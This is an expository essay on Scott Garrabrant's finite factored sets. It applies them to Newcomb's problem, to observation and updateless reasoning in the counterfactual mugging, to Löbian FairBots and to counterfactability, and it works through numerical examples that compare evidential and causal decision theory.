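So far the factorization has been an assumption, but the shares in the table are evidence about it. In a factored set with probabilities, the factors must be independent of one another, and C and P are not. If they were, 46% of people (0.7 × 0.66) would take only the closed box and find it full, but 63% do.

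C and M pass this test. The prediction is right for 90% of people whichever way they choose, so the share of each world is the product of the two separate probabilities, as in 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. P and M fail it, because the prediction is right in 0.63/0.66, or about 95%, of cases when the closed box is full, but only 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, when it is empty.

Pearl's method of inferring causes from statistics cannot order two correlated variables such as C and P, because either could influence the other, or a third variable could influence both. In the MIRI talk, Garrabrant objects that the method starts from a given list of variables, and that much of the inference is already done in choosing that list. Pearl would treat M as just an operation on C and P, but Garrabrant treats it as a partition on the same footing as the others, so one should also check whether C is independent of M. If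 it is, he can prove that C is strictly before P.

The proof needs two premises, that C and M are orthogonal and that M has more than one possible answer.

1. Anyone who knows P and M can work out C. So every factor in the history of C is in the history of P or of M.
2. C and M share no factors. So the whole history of C lies in the history of P, which means that C is before P.
3. By the same reasoning with C and M exchanged, the whole history of M lies in the history of P.
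4. M has more than one possible answer, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of P but not in the history of C. So C is *strictly* before P.

The four worlds may be a rough summary of a much larger factored set with factors that nobody has observed, and the proof still holds for the histories in that larger set. Given these numbers, then, the choice comes before the contents of the box, and so before the prediction that determined them.

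Garrabrant adds that such an inference is also about which concepts are basic. He imagines a symbol that is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. The symbol is "grue", a word borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, if it is either green and 0 or blue and 1. Number and colour are independent of each other, but grueness depends on both, so it counts as later and less basic than colour. In Newcomb's problem, "Is the prediction right?" corresponds to colour and "Is the box full?" to grueness.

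That sounds backwards, because we normally think a prediction has to exist before it can be right. It makes more sense if M stands for whether the predictor's equipment works on that occasion. A fault in the equipment is a separate source of randomness, and the prediction then results from the agent's choice and the fault together.

This argument works only for some probabilities, however. If exactly half of all people took only the closed box, M would be independent of P as well as of C, and the same proof would also put the contents strictly before the choice. This is one case of a wider problem with special probabilities.

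### The common cause and the equal error rates

A causal decision theorist will say that Garrabrant's proof is valid but its first premise is false. C and M are statistically independent in the table, but that doesn't mean they share no source. She thinks that the agent's state of mind causes both the choice and the prediction, and that the equal error rates are a coincidence.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of variables that are independent only by coincidence. If two coins are both fair, the result of one is no evidence about whether they match, even though whether they match depends on that coin. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, seeing heads on the first makes a match slightly more likely, so the two are no longer independent. Variables are orthogonal if they stay independent however the probabilities of the factors change.

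The causal theorist can construct a similar coincidence for Newcomb's problem. Suppose that 66% of people are disposed to take only the closed box, and that the predictor reads this disposition without error. Of these people, 21 in 22 act on their disposition and the rest take both boxes after all. Of the other 34%, 7 in 34 change their minds and take only the closed box. The shares of the four worlds are then

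- closed box, full: 0.66 × 21/22 = 0.63
- both boxes, full: 0.66 × 1/22 = 0.03
- closed box, empty: 0.34 × 7/34 = 0.07
- both boxes, empty: 0.34 × 27/34 = 0.27

which is exactly the table above. This story has three factors: the disposition, whether someone disposed to take one box would go through with it, and whether someone disposed to take both would. The history of the contents is the disposition alone, and the history of the choice is all three. So the contents are strictly before the choice. An agent who changes her mind at the last minute leaves the box as it was, and taking both is better by $1,000.

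The same frequencies therefore fit both orders. Garrabrant prefers his because the other requires finely tuned numbers. If the follow-through rates differed even slightly from 21 in 22 and 27 in 34, the predictor would in general be right more often about one group than the other. Garrabrant pointed out to Filan that Pearl's method also assumes that independence in the data is not an accident of this kind. A causal theorist who learns her graphs from statistics therefore can't simply reject the assumption.

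She could instead ask for data from several populations that differ in how common one-boxing is, which would let her tell the two stories apart. If the choice and the predictor's errors are separate factors, the predictor still correctly predicts 90% of each group when one-boxing becomes more common. In the story about dispositions, if the share of people disposed to one-box rises from 66% to 80% and follow-through rates stay the same, the predictor correctly predicts 95% of those who take only the closed box and 81% of those who take both.

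Nobody has observed this independence, though. The predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers because the storyteller stipulated it, most likely to keep the arithmetic simple. An exact independence found in nature would be a clue to how the data arose, but a stipulated one is evidence of very little. The evidential case for taking one box doesn't need equal accuracy. If the predictor were right about 92% of one-boxers and 85% of two-boxers, the closed box alone would be worth $920,000 on average and both boxes $151,000. But C and M would then be dependent, and the two-variable proof requires them to be independent.

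The weakness is plainer in Nozick's gene example. Suppose that 70% of the men in his situation go to graduate school, that 90% of those who go carry the gene, and that 90% of those who play baseball lack it. This is the same table, with "graduate school" in place of "closed box" and "carries the gene" in place of "full". By the same inference, a man's choice of career comes before the gene he was born with. A defender can answer that real genes are unlikely to produce such neat numbers, and that data on the parents' genes would soon break the independence. That is probably true, but it means that we need knowledge from outside the table to tell the gene from the predictor.

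In this example, the factorization encodes the verdict more than it explains it. Choosing C and M as factors means assuming that the prediction would still have been right if the agent had chosen differently, which two-boxers deny. The theory does make the disagreement smaller and more exact. A one-boxer no longer needs separate claims about backward causation, the meaning of "before" and the value of each act, since all three follow from the choice of factors. But the theory still lacks a reason, independent of the advice, to hold M fixed rather than P.

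### A perfect prediction and the choice are one question

Garrabrant also treats the choice and the prediction this way because of his view of what a variable is. He told Filan that the biggest philosophical difference between his theory and Pearl's is that he thinks a variable is nothing more than its information content. Two nodes in a causal graph that always have the same value can still be different nodes, with different arrows. But in a factored set, a variable is a partition, and two variables that have the same value in every world are the same partition. So if X′ is a copy of X, it makes no sense to ask which of them Y depends on.

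Statistics could not answer that question anyway, because once one knows X, learning X′ adds nothing about Y, and once one knows X′, learning X adds nothing. Causal graphs have trouble with such cases even when only one of the two variables determines the other. Garrabrant and colleagues consider cases where many small quantities determine a larger one, as the energies of the particles in a gas determine its temperature. If one adds a noisy measurement of the temperature, the temperature screens off the energies from the measurement. The energies also screen off the temperature from the measurement, because they completely determine the temperature. The natural graph has arrows from the energies to the temperature and from there to the measurement. It represents the first fact but not the second, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no other graph does better.

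When Filan asked about a predictor that never errs, Garrabrant applied this directly, treating what the agent does as one variable at a single point in logical time. That variable affects both how the boxes are filled and which ones are taken. He said the situation seems to contain a loop only because physical time and logical time appear to run in different directions.

In the table of worlds, a perfect predictor removes the two rows in which the prediction is wrong, leaving "closed box, full" and "both boxes, empty". The agent can have $1,000,000 in the first or $1,000 in the second. C and P now divide the worlds in the same way, so they are one question, and M has the same answer in both worlds. Two is prime, so a set of two worlds has only one factorization. Its single factor is the choice, which is also the contents of the closed box, so a two-boxer can't hold the contents fixed while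 the choice varies.

Functional decision theory reaches the same conclusion by using one node for all copies of a computation, but applying it requires knowing which physical processes compute the same function. Garrabrant's test is simpler, since one only has to check whether two questions ever have different answers, but the difficulty returns in choosing which worlds to check. He granted to Filan that two real calculators are not exact copies, since either could break, but said that they can still count as copies in a high-level model. A two-boxer will want a more detailed model that includes the world where the agent takes the second box when the first is full, even if that world has probability zero, because nothing physical prevents it. Once the worlds with wrong predictions are included, C and P are different questions again and can both be factors.

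The same point applies to the common cause. Suppose that brain states come in two kinds, that each kind always leads to its own choice, and that the scanner fails 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. The brain state and the choice then divide the set of worlds in the same way. "The brain state caused the prediction" and "the choice came before the prediction" describe one factored set, with C and M as its factors, and the equal error rates are no coincidence. To separate the two descriptions, the causal theorist has to add worlds in which the agent acts against her brain state, which are the worlds that Pearl's interventions describe.

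## What an agent can observe, and what can come before its choice, 2021

If an agent's choice is a factor, almost nothing can come before it, but real agents check the weather and form expectations before they act. In the last part of his paper on finite factored sets, Garrabrant applies the theory to embedded agents. He defines what it means for an agent to observe something and suggests how a forecast of a choice's results can come before the choice. He presents these ideas as speculative and expects some of them to fail.

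### Facts that an agent may safely assume

Garrabrant represents an agent by a partition A of the possible worlds, whose parts are its options. A second partition, W, covers everything the agent cares about. The agent observes an event E, such as "it is raining", if two conditions hold:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E happens. In other words, the choice doesn't affect whether E holds.
2. Within the worlds where E does not happen, A is orthogonal to W. So if E is false, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about.

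An agent that meets both conditions can safely act as if E were true, even if it doesn't know whether E is true and even if E is false. Suppose a committee of eleven decides by majority, and one member cares only about whether the motion passes. She can vote as if the other ten had split five to five, because her vote doesn't affect theirs and can't change the result unless they split evenly. In Garrabrant's sense, she "observes" the tie before anybody has counted the votes. His definition covers what an agent may take for granted, which is only part of what people ordinarily mean by observing.

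The second condition involves histories within a subset of the worlds. Garrabrant defines such a history as the smallest set of factors that settles the answer within the subset and meets one further requirement: combining those factors from one world in the subset with all other factors from another must give a world that is also in the subset. Suppose somebody tosses two coins and announces that they match. The history of "Did the first coin land heads?" then contains both coins, because changing the first coin alone would break the match. New information can therefore lengthen a history as well as shorten it.

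A short calculation shows why the assumption is safe. Let *p* be the probability of E. The value of an option *a* is

V(*a*) = *p* · V(*a*, given E) + (1 − *p*) · V(*a*, given not-E).

The first condition makes *p* the same for every option, and the second does the same for V(*a*, given not-E). The options therefore differ only in V(*a*, given E), so the best option given E is also the best overall.

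### One part of the agent for each answer

A woman who checks the weather before going out can plan to carry an umbrella only in rain. By the definition above, she doesn't observe rain, because her choice as a whole also matters when the sun shines. Garrabrant therefore gives a second definition, for questions with several answers. An agent observes a question X if its choice is orthogonal to X and can be split into parts, one for each answer, so that each part makes a difference to W only when X has that answer.

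The umbrella example needs three factors: the weather, her plan for rain and her plan for sunshine.

| Question | History in all worlds | History if it rains | History if it is sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the weather? | weather | none | none |
| What is her plan for rain? | plan for rain | plan for rain | plan for rain |
| What is her plan for sunshine? | plan for sunshine | plan for sunshine | plan for sunshine |
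| Does she carry an umbrella? | all three | plan for rain | plan for sunshine |

She cares about the weather and whether she has an umbrella. She has one plan for rain and one for sunshine, and neither affects the weather. If it is sunny, her plan for rain shares no factor with anything she cares about, and if it rains, the same is true of her plan for sunshine. So she observes the weather.

If she has to decide without checking, she has a single factor, "umbrella or no umbrella". It has only two options, so it can't be split into a part that matters only in rain and a part that matters only in sunshine. So she doesn't observe the weather, which is the same result as in Cartesian frames.

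Garrabrant thinks of the parts as subagents. He explained to Filan that C is a subagent of D if D screens off C from the world. His example is a team that affects the world only through its official output. Anyone who knows the output learns nothing more about the world from what one member said in a private meeting. Garrabrant pointed out that the definition still holds if one swaps the subagent and the world. Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would remove this oddity. Garrabrant saw no good reason to add a restriction, because he wanted definitions that work without first deciding which things are agents. The definitions therefore can't be used to find agents, as with Shah's atmosphere.

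### The transparent boxes and the lost coin toss

According to Garrabrant, Drescher's transparent boxes violate the first condition for observing, and Nesov's counterfactual mugging violates the second. Small models with a perfect predictor show how each violation occurs.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has one plan for a full large box and another for an empty one. The predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing the box full, and fills it or leaves it empty accordingly. This puts the plan for a full box in the history of the box's contents, so the choice is not orthogonal to them. The second condition does hold for this plan, because if the box is empty, the payoff depends only on the plan for an empty box.

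So the agent can see $1,000,000 without observing it in Garrabrant's sense. If it could take the full box for granted, it would do best to take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Because it can't, it has to compare a plan that leads to a full box and $1,000,000 with a plan that leads to an empty box and at most $1,000.

In the counterfactual mugging, the factors are the coin and whether the agent pays when asked. The agent sees tails, and its choice doesn't affect the coin, so the first condition holds. But if the coin had landed heads, the agent would have received $10,000 if it is one that pays and nothing otherwise, so its choice also matters in worlds where tails is false. An agent that considers only the worlds where the coin lands tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, but paying is worth $4,950 on average over all the worlds.

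| Part of the choice | What the agent sees | Does the choice affect this? | Does the choice matter if this is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan for rain | rain | no | no |
| plan for a full box | a full box | yes | no |
| paying on tails | tails | no | yes |

### Whether the conditions give a reason to be updateless

These verdicts match those of an updateless agent, but the conditions don't derive them from anything more basic. The calculation that justifies them takes the updateless standpoint, since it averages over all the worlds, including those the agent has already ruled out by observation. Someone who has seen tails and cares only about what happens from now on can reply that the worlds with heads no longer count.

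Her attitude fits the definition. If W records her winnings on tails but treats all worlds with heads as alike, her choice makes no difference to W on heads. Both conditions then hold, and she observes tails and refuses to pay. So the verdict on the counterfactual mugging depends on whether W includes results in worlds the agent has ruled out, and Garrabrant's definition takes W as given.

She can't escape this way with the transparent boxes, because the first condition doesn't mention W. The dispute there is about what the factors are. A two-boxer who treats the contents of the box as a separate factor will say that the choice doesn't affect the contents, and then both conditions hold.

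The definition is still useful because it separates two reasons for not updating that people often confuse. But a failed condition does not necessarily mean that updating leads to the wrong choice. Suppose Omega is a poor judge of character who, on heads, gives the $10,000 to 50.5% of those who would pay and to 50% of those who would not. Being someone who pays then gains only $50 on average on heads and loses $100 on tails, so refusing is better by $25 per game. The second condition still fails, but an agent that treated tails as certain would correctly refuse.

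Garrabrant suggests that an agent can also assume orthogonality to simplify a decision. An agent that sees a coin landed heads might assume that its choice has no effect in the worlds where the coin landed tails. This may be only approximately true, but embedded agents have to rely on approximations anyway. The corresponding assumption about tails costs nothing with the poor judge but $4,950 per game with a reliable Omega.

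To tell these cases apart, an agent has to estimate what its choice does in the other worlds, which the orthogonality assumption was meant to make unnecessary. The agent could assume orthogonality by default and drop the assumption when it sees signs that somebody is predicting what it will do. Sensible people seem to do this, and they update on what they see in nearly everything they do without losing anything by it. But if orthogonality is assumed for convenience, then any order of time based on it is also assumed for convenience.

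### Rough forecasts before the choice and details after it

An agent usually chooses by considering what will follow, but what follows depends on the choice. Filan used a game of Go to illustrate the problem. If his expectation of the next few moves counts as a rough version of what happens, the arrows form a loop from what happens to his expectation, then to his move, and back to what happens.

Garrabrant believes such loops come from confusing a thing with a rough version of it. In MIRI's *Saving Time*, he proposes that an abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the physical consequences. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, he places an abstract model of the action before the filling of the boxes.

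Causal graphs don't easily let the rough version come before the detailed one, as Garrabrant wants. The rough version can be calculated from the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to rough. Leaving out that arrow and placing the rough version earlier doesn't help much, because someone could add a second copy of the rough version after the detailed one, and nothing in the graph would explain why the two copies could not trade places.

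In a factored set, by contrast, the two copies are the same partition, and a coarser question is never later than a finer one. Suppose a woman is planning dinner at a food hall with an Italian kitchen and a Thai kitchen. The factors are the cuisine, whether she orders the first or second dish on the menu, and whether the kitchen is slow.

| Question | History |
|---|---|
| Will she eat Italian or Thai food? | cuisine |
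| What will she order? | cuisine, dish |
| How will the evening go in detail? | cuisine, dish, kitchen |

Each question is strictly before the next. The first is a rough version of the last, and her order comes between them, so there is no loop.

The example works because the forecast "She will eat Italian food" is part of the full description of the evening, so it is never wrong. A real forecast can be wrong, which means it is not just a coarser version of what happens. Garrabrant accepted in his conversation with Filan that there would not really be an arrow from the model to the outcome when the model is only a noisy approximation. But such a forecast seldom creates a loop. Someone who expects heavy traffic because there was heavy traffic last Friday is reasoning from the past, so her expectation comes before her choice of route in the ordinary way.

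The proposal therefore matters most when the prediction and the outcome are very tightly linked, as when a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. Garrabrant told Filan that the usual Newcomb's problem does not really need abstraction, since the agent can't see the prediction. The need for abstraction is clearer when the agent can partly simulate the predictor. The prediction is then part of the agent's computation, so it must leave out some steps of that computation.

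For the two FairBots, which cooperate by proof, Garrabrant's rough version is the abstract proof, and the detailed version is the run of each program. One can model this with four factors, two for each program: whether it is a FairBot or always defects, and the order in which it searches for proofs. Each program cooperates exactly when both are FairBots. "Does the first cooperate?", "Does the second cooperate?" and "Is there a proof that both cooperate?" have the same answer in every world, so they are one question. The history of that question contains both programs' types. The history of each program's full run contains both types and that program's search order. So the existence of a proof is strictly before both runs, and neither run is before the other.

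This is the best case for Garrabrant's proposal. Here the two acts of cooperation are a single fact, whereas in a causal graph each seemed to cause the other. The model also explains why replacing either program with a defector changes what both do, since both types are in the shared history. But it may not keep everything Garrabrant wanted, because he had called the loop an important part of the structure, and the model has no loop. The proof doesn't come first either, since its existence depends on which programs are playing. Varying the proof while holding both programs fixed would require worlds in which Löb's theorem fails, so the problem of logical counterfactuals remains.

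### A forecast in the past of a free choice

Garrabrant's remedy for loops places the agent's forecast strictly before the choice, which conflicts with treating the choice as a factor. Only a question with one possible answer can be strictly before a factor, so an informative forecast can't be. Even a rough version of the choice would have the same history as the choice, so neither would be strictly before the other. The planned dinner avoids the conflict only because her order has two factors in its history.

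This example and the conclusions drawn from it are this report's own analysis. A woman is deciding whether to go to a café. Her forecast *m* is 1 if she expects the café to be busy and 0 if she expects it to be quiet. Her mood *a* is 1 if she wants quiet and 0 if she wants company. The forecast and the mood are independent factors. She goes if the café suits her mood, so her choice is *m* XOR *a*, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

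| Forecast *m* | Mood *a* | Choice *m* XOR *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0, quiet | 0, wants company | 0, stays at home |
| 0, quiet | 1, wants quiet | 1, goes |
| 1, busy | 0, wants company | 1, goes |
| 1, busy | 1, wants quiet | 0, stays at home |

The history of the choice is {*m*, *a*}, and the history of the forecast is {*m*}. The forecast is therefore strictly before the choice, as Garrabrant's remedy requires, but the choice is not a factor. If we change the choice from "goes" to "stays at home" in the third row, either her mood or her forecast must have been different, and the model doesn't determine which.

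Now suppose the forecast is "busy". Two worlds remain, and in them the choice depends on *a* alone. The forecast has only one possible answer, so its history is empty. The two worlds have a single factor, and the choice and the mood are the same question. Conditioning on the forecast has made the choice a factor again, and changing the choice has one definite result.

In return, the agent has to update by discarding the worlds with the other forecast. Updating is harmless if Garrabrant's conditions for observing hold. In the umbrella example, whether the woman carries an umbrella has three factors in its history. Given rain, only her plan for rain remains, and that plan has no effect when the sun shines. Updating does harm in the counterfactual mugging. Given tails, none of the remaining worlds contains Omega's payment on heads, so paying only loses the agent $100.

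An updateless agent would instead treat her plan as the choice. In the café example, the plan is the mood bit, which is either "go if it is busy" or "go if it is quiet". The plan is a factor without any conditioning, but the forecast is orthogonal to the plan and so is not in the plan's past.

| What counts as the choice | Is it a factor? | Is the forecast strictly before it? | Worlds considered |
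|---|---|---|---|
| going or staying | no | yes | all |
| going or staying, given "busy" | yes | only trivially, since its answer is fixed | those with "busy" |
| the plan | yes | no, it is orthogonal | all |

None of these descriptions gives her a choice that is a factor and has an informative forecast in its past. To make her choice a factor, she must either discard the worlds with the other forecast or treat her plan as the choice, and the forecast is not in the plan's past.

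One can also read the same four worlds with *m* as a prediction of the choice and *a* as whether she defies it. The prediction is then right only when *a* is 0. If it must be right in every world, the two worlds with *a* = 1 disappear, and the prediction and the choice become one question. So an infallible prediction of a whole choice is never strictly before that choice. A rougher prediction has the same problem. "She will go" leaves out almost everything about her deliberation, but she can still hear it and stay at home.

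Frequencies also cannot determine the order if both bits are fair, because the forecast then gives no evidence about the choice, just as the result of one fair coin toss gives no evidence about whether it matches another.

### Orders of time that depend on a condition

Garrabrant also defines *conditional time*, which orders questions within a subset of the worlds. X is before Y given E if, in the worlds where E holds, the history of X is contained in the history of Y. He wasn't sure the notion had any deep meaning, but thought it might help when time seems to run in several directions at different levels of description or under different assumptions.

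Another example devised for this report shows that conditional time can even reverse an order. A file contains a firm's sales and costs. A printer prints both figures if it has enough ink and only the sales if it does not. The history of the file's contents is {sales, costs}, and the history of the printed page is {sales, costs, ink}, so the file is strictly before the page. Given that the printer is low on ink, the page depends only on the sales, and its history is {sales}. The theory then counts the page as strictly before the file it was printed from, because the page is now the less informative of the two.

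Garrabrant hoped to use such reversals to define an agent. In *Saving Time*, he gives "agency is time travel" as his best short definition. An agent predicts what its actions will lead to and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the consequence causes the action. In his conversation with Filan, he gives the example of driving to the store because he is going to eat some food. Inside the agent, the meal comes before the drive and explains it, although physically the drive happens first.

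Factored sets made this definition harder for him to use. He had developed them partly to find the real order of time, and talk of time travel makes less sense in that order. He told Filan that he felt more confused than before about how to define agents. His "vague hope" was that agents are things whose different orders of time tend to conflict, with conditional time providing those orders.

The printer is a problem for this hope, because its two orders disagree even though it isn't an agent. A definition of agency would have to specify which kind of disagreement counts, presumably one that involves a forecast of results and a choice based on that forecast. Garrabrant did not specify the kind, and a definition that mentions forecasts and choices would already contain much of what it was supposed to explain.

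Some readers reject the idea of time travel altogether. In an online discussion in 2026, a critic argued that neither feedback nor forecasting is backward causation. When someone turns up a thermostat, the room later reaches the chosen temperature, but that later temperature doesn't switch on the heating. The thermostat does, after comparing the present temperature with the setting. If a window is open on a very cold day, the heating still comes on, although the room never gets warm. The critic said much the same about people, who act on their present ideas about the future and carry out even plans that are going to fail.

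Another participant tested the idea with potato chips. Someone who avoids chips because they have always made her feel ill will also avoid a new kind that would not. Someone who has always enjoyed them will eat from a spoiled bag. Changing the future result would not change the decision, but changing the past experience would. By Woodward's test, which asks what would change under an intervention, the result is therefore not a cause of the decision.

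That is a good reason not to take the slogan literally. But it barely weakens Garrabrant's proposal for removing loops, which also puts the forecast before the choice and the choice before its detailed results. In the same discussion, a defender of the slogan said that the forecast and the later outcome share an algorithm, which comes before both in logical time. This explanation fits a predictor who runs the agent's algorithm, because a different output would change both the prediction and the act. It doesn't fit the potato chips, because the eater's memory and the contents of the bag share no algorithm, and she can be wrong.

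## When changing a choice has a definite result, 2022

In the café example, changing "goes" to "stays at home" had no single result, because either the woman's mood or her forecast could have been different. An agent comparing options needs to know when a change has no single result, because the value of an option she doesn't take depends on what would have followed from it. In 2022, Garrabrant proposed a test for whether such a change has a definite result, and used it to restate the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory.

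### Replacing part of a world

The test relies on Garrabrant's chimera function. For a set of factors *C*, a source world *s* and a starting world *t*, the function

χ_*C*(*s*, *t*)

returns the world that has the answers of *s* to the factors in *C* and the answers of *t* to all the others. Suppose the woman at the food hall ate Italian food, ordered the first dish on the menu and waited for a slow kitchen. In another world she eats Thai food, orders the second dish and the kitchen is fast. Replacing only the cuisine gives a world where she eats Thai food, orders the first dish and waits.

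Garrabrant lists this operation's rules. Replacing no factors leaves the starting world as it was, and replacing all of them gives the source world. If one replaces the same factors twice, only the second replacement counts. The operation always gives exactly one world, but difficulties arise in changing the answer to a question that depends on several factors, like the choice in the café example.

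### Events that screen off their own history

Garrabrant's first definition, from 2021, applies to whole questions. A question is *counterfactable* if its answer settles every factor in its history. "Which cuisine?" is counterfactable. So is "Which cuisine and which dish?", because its answer settles both factors in its history. "How many of the two coins landed heads?" is not, because the answer "one" leaves open which coin landed heads.

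That requirement is often stricter than an agent needs. Someone who receives a dollar for each head doesn't care which coins landed heads. Garrabrant therefore also defined a weaker version, relative to a partition W of everything the agent cares about. A question is counterfactable relative to W if its answer screens off its history from W. In the example, the number of heads is counterfactable relative to the winnings.

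The 2022 definition applies to single events, so one can test each option of a choice separately. An event E is counterfactable relative to W if, given E, every question that comes before "Does E happen?" is orthogonal to W. Roughly, E may leave open only those parts of its history that make no further difference to anything the agent cares about.

| Event, with two coins and a dollar per head | What it leaves open | Winnings | Counterfactable relative to the winnings? |
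|---|---|---|---|
| both coins land heads | nothing | $2 | yes |
| exactly one lands heads | which coin | $1 | yes |
| they do not both land heads | both coins, except that one must land tails | $0 or $1 | no |

The first and last events are the two answers to the question "Did both coins land heads?" The question as a whole fails the 2021 definition. Under the 2022 definition, the answer "yes" passes and "no" fails, which fits how people talk. It is clear what someone would have won if both coins had landed heads, but unclear what she would have won if they hadn't.

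If an event passes, making it true has a unique result, as far as the agent cares. The argument has three steps.

1. To make E true in a given world, copy the factors in E's history from some world where E holds and leave the other factors alone. These factors settle whether E holds, so E holds in the new world.
2. Somebody else might copy them from a different world where E holds. The two results then agree on every factor outside E's history.
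3. If the results differed in something the agent cares about, some factor in E's history would be open given E and would also make a difference to W. The definition rules this out.

When the choice is a factor, every option meets the condition. In the example of the apple, the pear and the plum, the history of "She picks the pear" contains only the choice of fruit. Picking the pear settles that choice, so the condition holds whatever she cares about. "She does not pick the apple" leaves open whether she picks the pear or the plum, so it fails the condition if she prefers pears to plums.

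An option can also pass when the choice is not a factor. Ordering the second Thai dish, for example, fixes two factors and leaves none of its history open. In general, an event passes for every W exactly when it consists of fixing the answers to some set of factors.

A definite result may not be the right one. The choice is a factor in two of the three factorizations of Newcomb's problem, and these two give different results for the closed box when the choice changes.

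### Finding a more specific event

Garrabrant thinks events fail the test because they are too coarse. He compares them to an image with fewer pixels than the monitor that displays it. There may be no single best way to fill in the missing pixels.

This led him to recast the problem of decision theory. If an event E is not counterfactable, one looks for a counterfactable event E′ that lies inside E and is no later than E, and makes E′ true instead. "No later" means that the history of E′ contains only factors from the history of E. Without that requirement, E′ could always be a single complete world, which is trivially counterfactable, but making it true would also fix the weather on the other side of the Earth.

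There is always at least one suitable E′, because one can fix all the factors in E's history to some combination of answers for which E holds. Usually there are several, with different results. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, discusses an example of this from Frank Jackson. There is no safety net below, and two people consider what would have happened if one of them had jumped. One holds fixed that there is no net and concludes that the jumper would have died. The other holds fixed that the jumper has no death wish and concludes that there would have been a net. Gallow thinks they make different claims because they hold different things fixed.

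In Garrabrant's terms, suppose the person jumps if there is a net or if she has a death wish, and that these are two independent factors. "She jumps" is then too coarse, because it contains both "there is a net" and "she has a death wish", which are each counterfactable and no later than the jump. She survives if the first is made true and dies if the second is.

Garrabrant shows that evidential and causal decision theory each give a way to choose E′, though he considers both bad. The evidential method requires a probability for each answer to each factor. It divides E into pieces, one for each combination of answers to all the factors in E's history. It then picks a piece at random, using the probabilities given E, and makes that piece true. Averaged over all starting worlds, the results have the same probabilities as conditioning on E would give. But for any particular starting world, this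 method leaves everything orthogonal to E unchanged, which ordinary conditioning does not do.

The causal recipe needs a causal graph, and it works only for events that set some nodes to particular values. Each node has one factor, whose possible answers are complete rules for how the node responds to its parents. If the weather is the only parent of "Does she carry an umbrella?", there are four rules: always, never, only in rain and only in dry weather. To make her carry an umbrella, the recipe selects the rule "always" and leaves the weather unchanged. This has the same effect as Pearl's deletion of arrows.

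Suppose it rains on half of all days, and she follows the rule "only in rain" with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. She then carries an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, so it rains on 80% of the days she carries one. The probability of rain is therefore 0.8 after the evidential recipe has made her carry an umbrella, but still 0.5 after the causal recipe has done so.

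In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's brain state takes the place of the weather. The evidential recipe for "she takes only the closed box" often changes the brain state too, and therefore the prediction. The causal recipe selects the rule "take only the closed box, whatever the brain state", which leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Why the two theories agree on counterfactable options

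Suppose E is already counterfactable relative to W. Both recipes change only factors in E's history, and both lead to a world where E holds. If they start from the same world, their results can therefore differ only in E's history, which E screens off from everything the agent cares about. Both recipes therefore leave the agent as well off as making E true directly.

When every option is counterfactable, evidential and causal agents therefore agree on the value of each option and make the same choice. The woman with the umbrella is an example, if her choice is the rule itself. The option "always carry an umbrella" has only that rule in its history. Neither recipe changes the weather, so both leave the probability of rain at 0.5.

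This result doesn't settle how many boxes an agent should take. If the factors are the choice and the correctness of the prediction, both theories recommend taking only the closed box. If the factors are the choice and the contents, they recommend taking both boxes. On this account, the two camps disagree about which details to add to "she takes only the closed box" when her brain state is part of that choice's history.

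Garrabrant's argument also covers only agents that choose before observing anything, so its "causal" agent is already updateless. The argument doesn't apply directly to someone who has looked into a transparent box and now wants to act on what she sees.

### A dilemma with shared and private reasoning

Garrabrant's example of a coarse event is a prisoner's dilemma against someone with a similar psychology. He makes part of his decision through reasoning that both players share, and part through reasoning that only he does. The opponent's move depends on the shared reasoning and is independent of the rest. Garrabrant gave no numbers, so the following illustration and its payoffs are this report's own.

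Ruth and Sam play a prisoner's dilemma. A shared bit Z is 1 if a line of reasoning they both follow favours cooperation, which happens with probability 0.4. A private bit N is 1 if a further consideration that occurs only to Ruth favours cooperation, which happens with probability 0.5. Ruth cooperates if either bit is 1, and Sam cooperates if Z is 1. Ruth receives 3 points if only she defects, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates.

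| Z | N | Probability | Ruth | Sam | Ruth's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | defects | defects | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | cooperates | defects | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |

"Ruth defects" is counterfactable, because it happens only when both bits are 0. Sam then defects too, so defecting gives her 1 point. "Ruth cooperates" is too coarse to be counterfactable, because it covers three combinations of the bits and her points depend on which one holds. One can make it more specific in several ways.

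- Evidential weighting: Ruth cooperates with probability 0.7, and Z is 1 in 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, of these cases. Cooperating is worth 0.57 × 2, or about 1.14.
- Setting Z to 1: Sam cooperates as well, so cooperating is worth 2.
- Setting N to 1: Z is still 1 with probability 0.4, so cooperating is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.

Ruth should therefore cooperate on the first two readings and defect on the third. Both bits are factors in the history of her act, and the framework does not determine which of them she should regard herself as setting.

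Garrabrant thinks the answer depends on how the agent reaches her decision, and that she has to find it by introspection. He expects it to lie somewhere between the evidential and causal extremes, but he has no procedure for finding it. Ruth can at least work out how much the question matters. If she gives probability *r* to now settling the shared bit and 1 − *r* to settling the private one, cooperating is worth 2*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*), which is more than 1 when *r* exceeds one sixth.

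Comparing these values to 1 has another problem. Ruth defects only if both bits are set to 0, whereas setting either bit to 1 is enough to make her cooperate. If she controls only one bit, she can't choose to defect, because the other bit is left to chance.

| What Ruth controls | Value of setting it to 1 | Value of setting it to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| shared bit | 2 | 0.5 |
| private bit | 0.8 | 1.4 |

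Setting the private bit to 0 is worth more than defecting, because Ruth then still cooperates with Sam whenever the shared reasoning favours it. The better value for each bit is the same as in the earlier comparison, though the differences are larger. With other numbers, the two comparisons could give different results, because Garrabrant's method chooses a specific event for each option separately, and these events need not involve the same factors.

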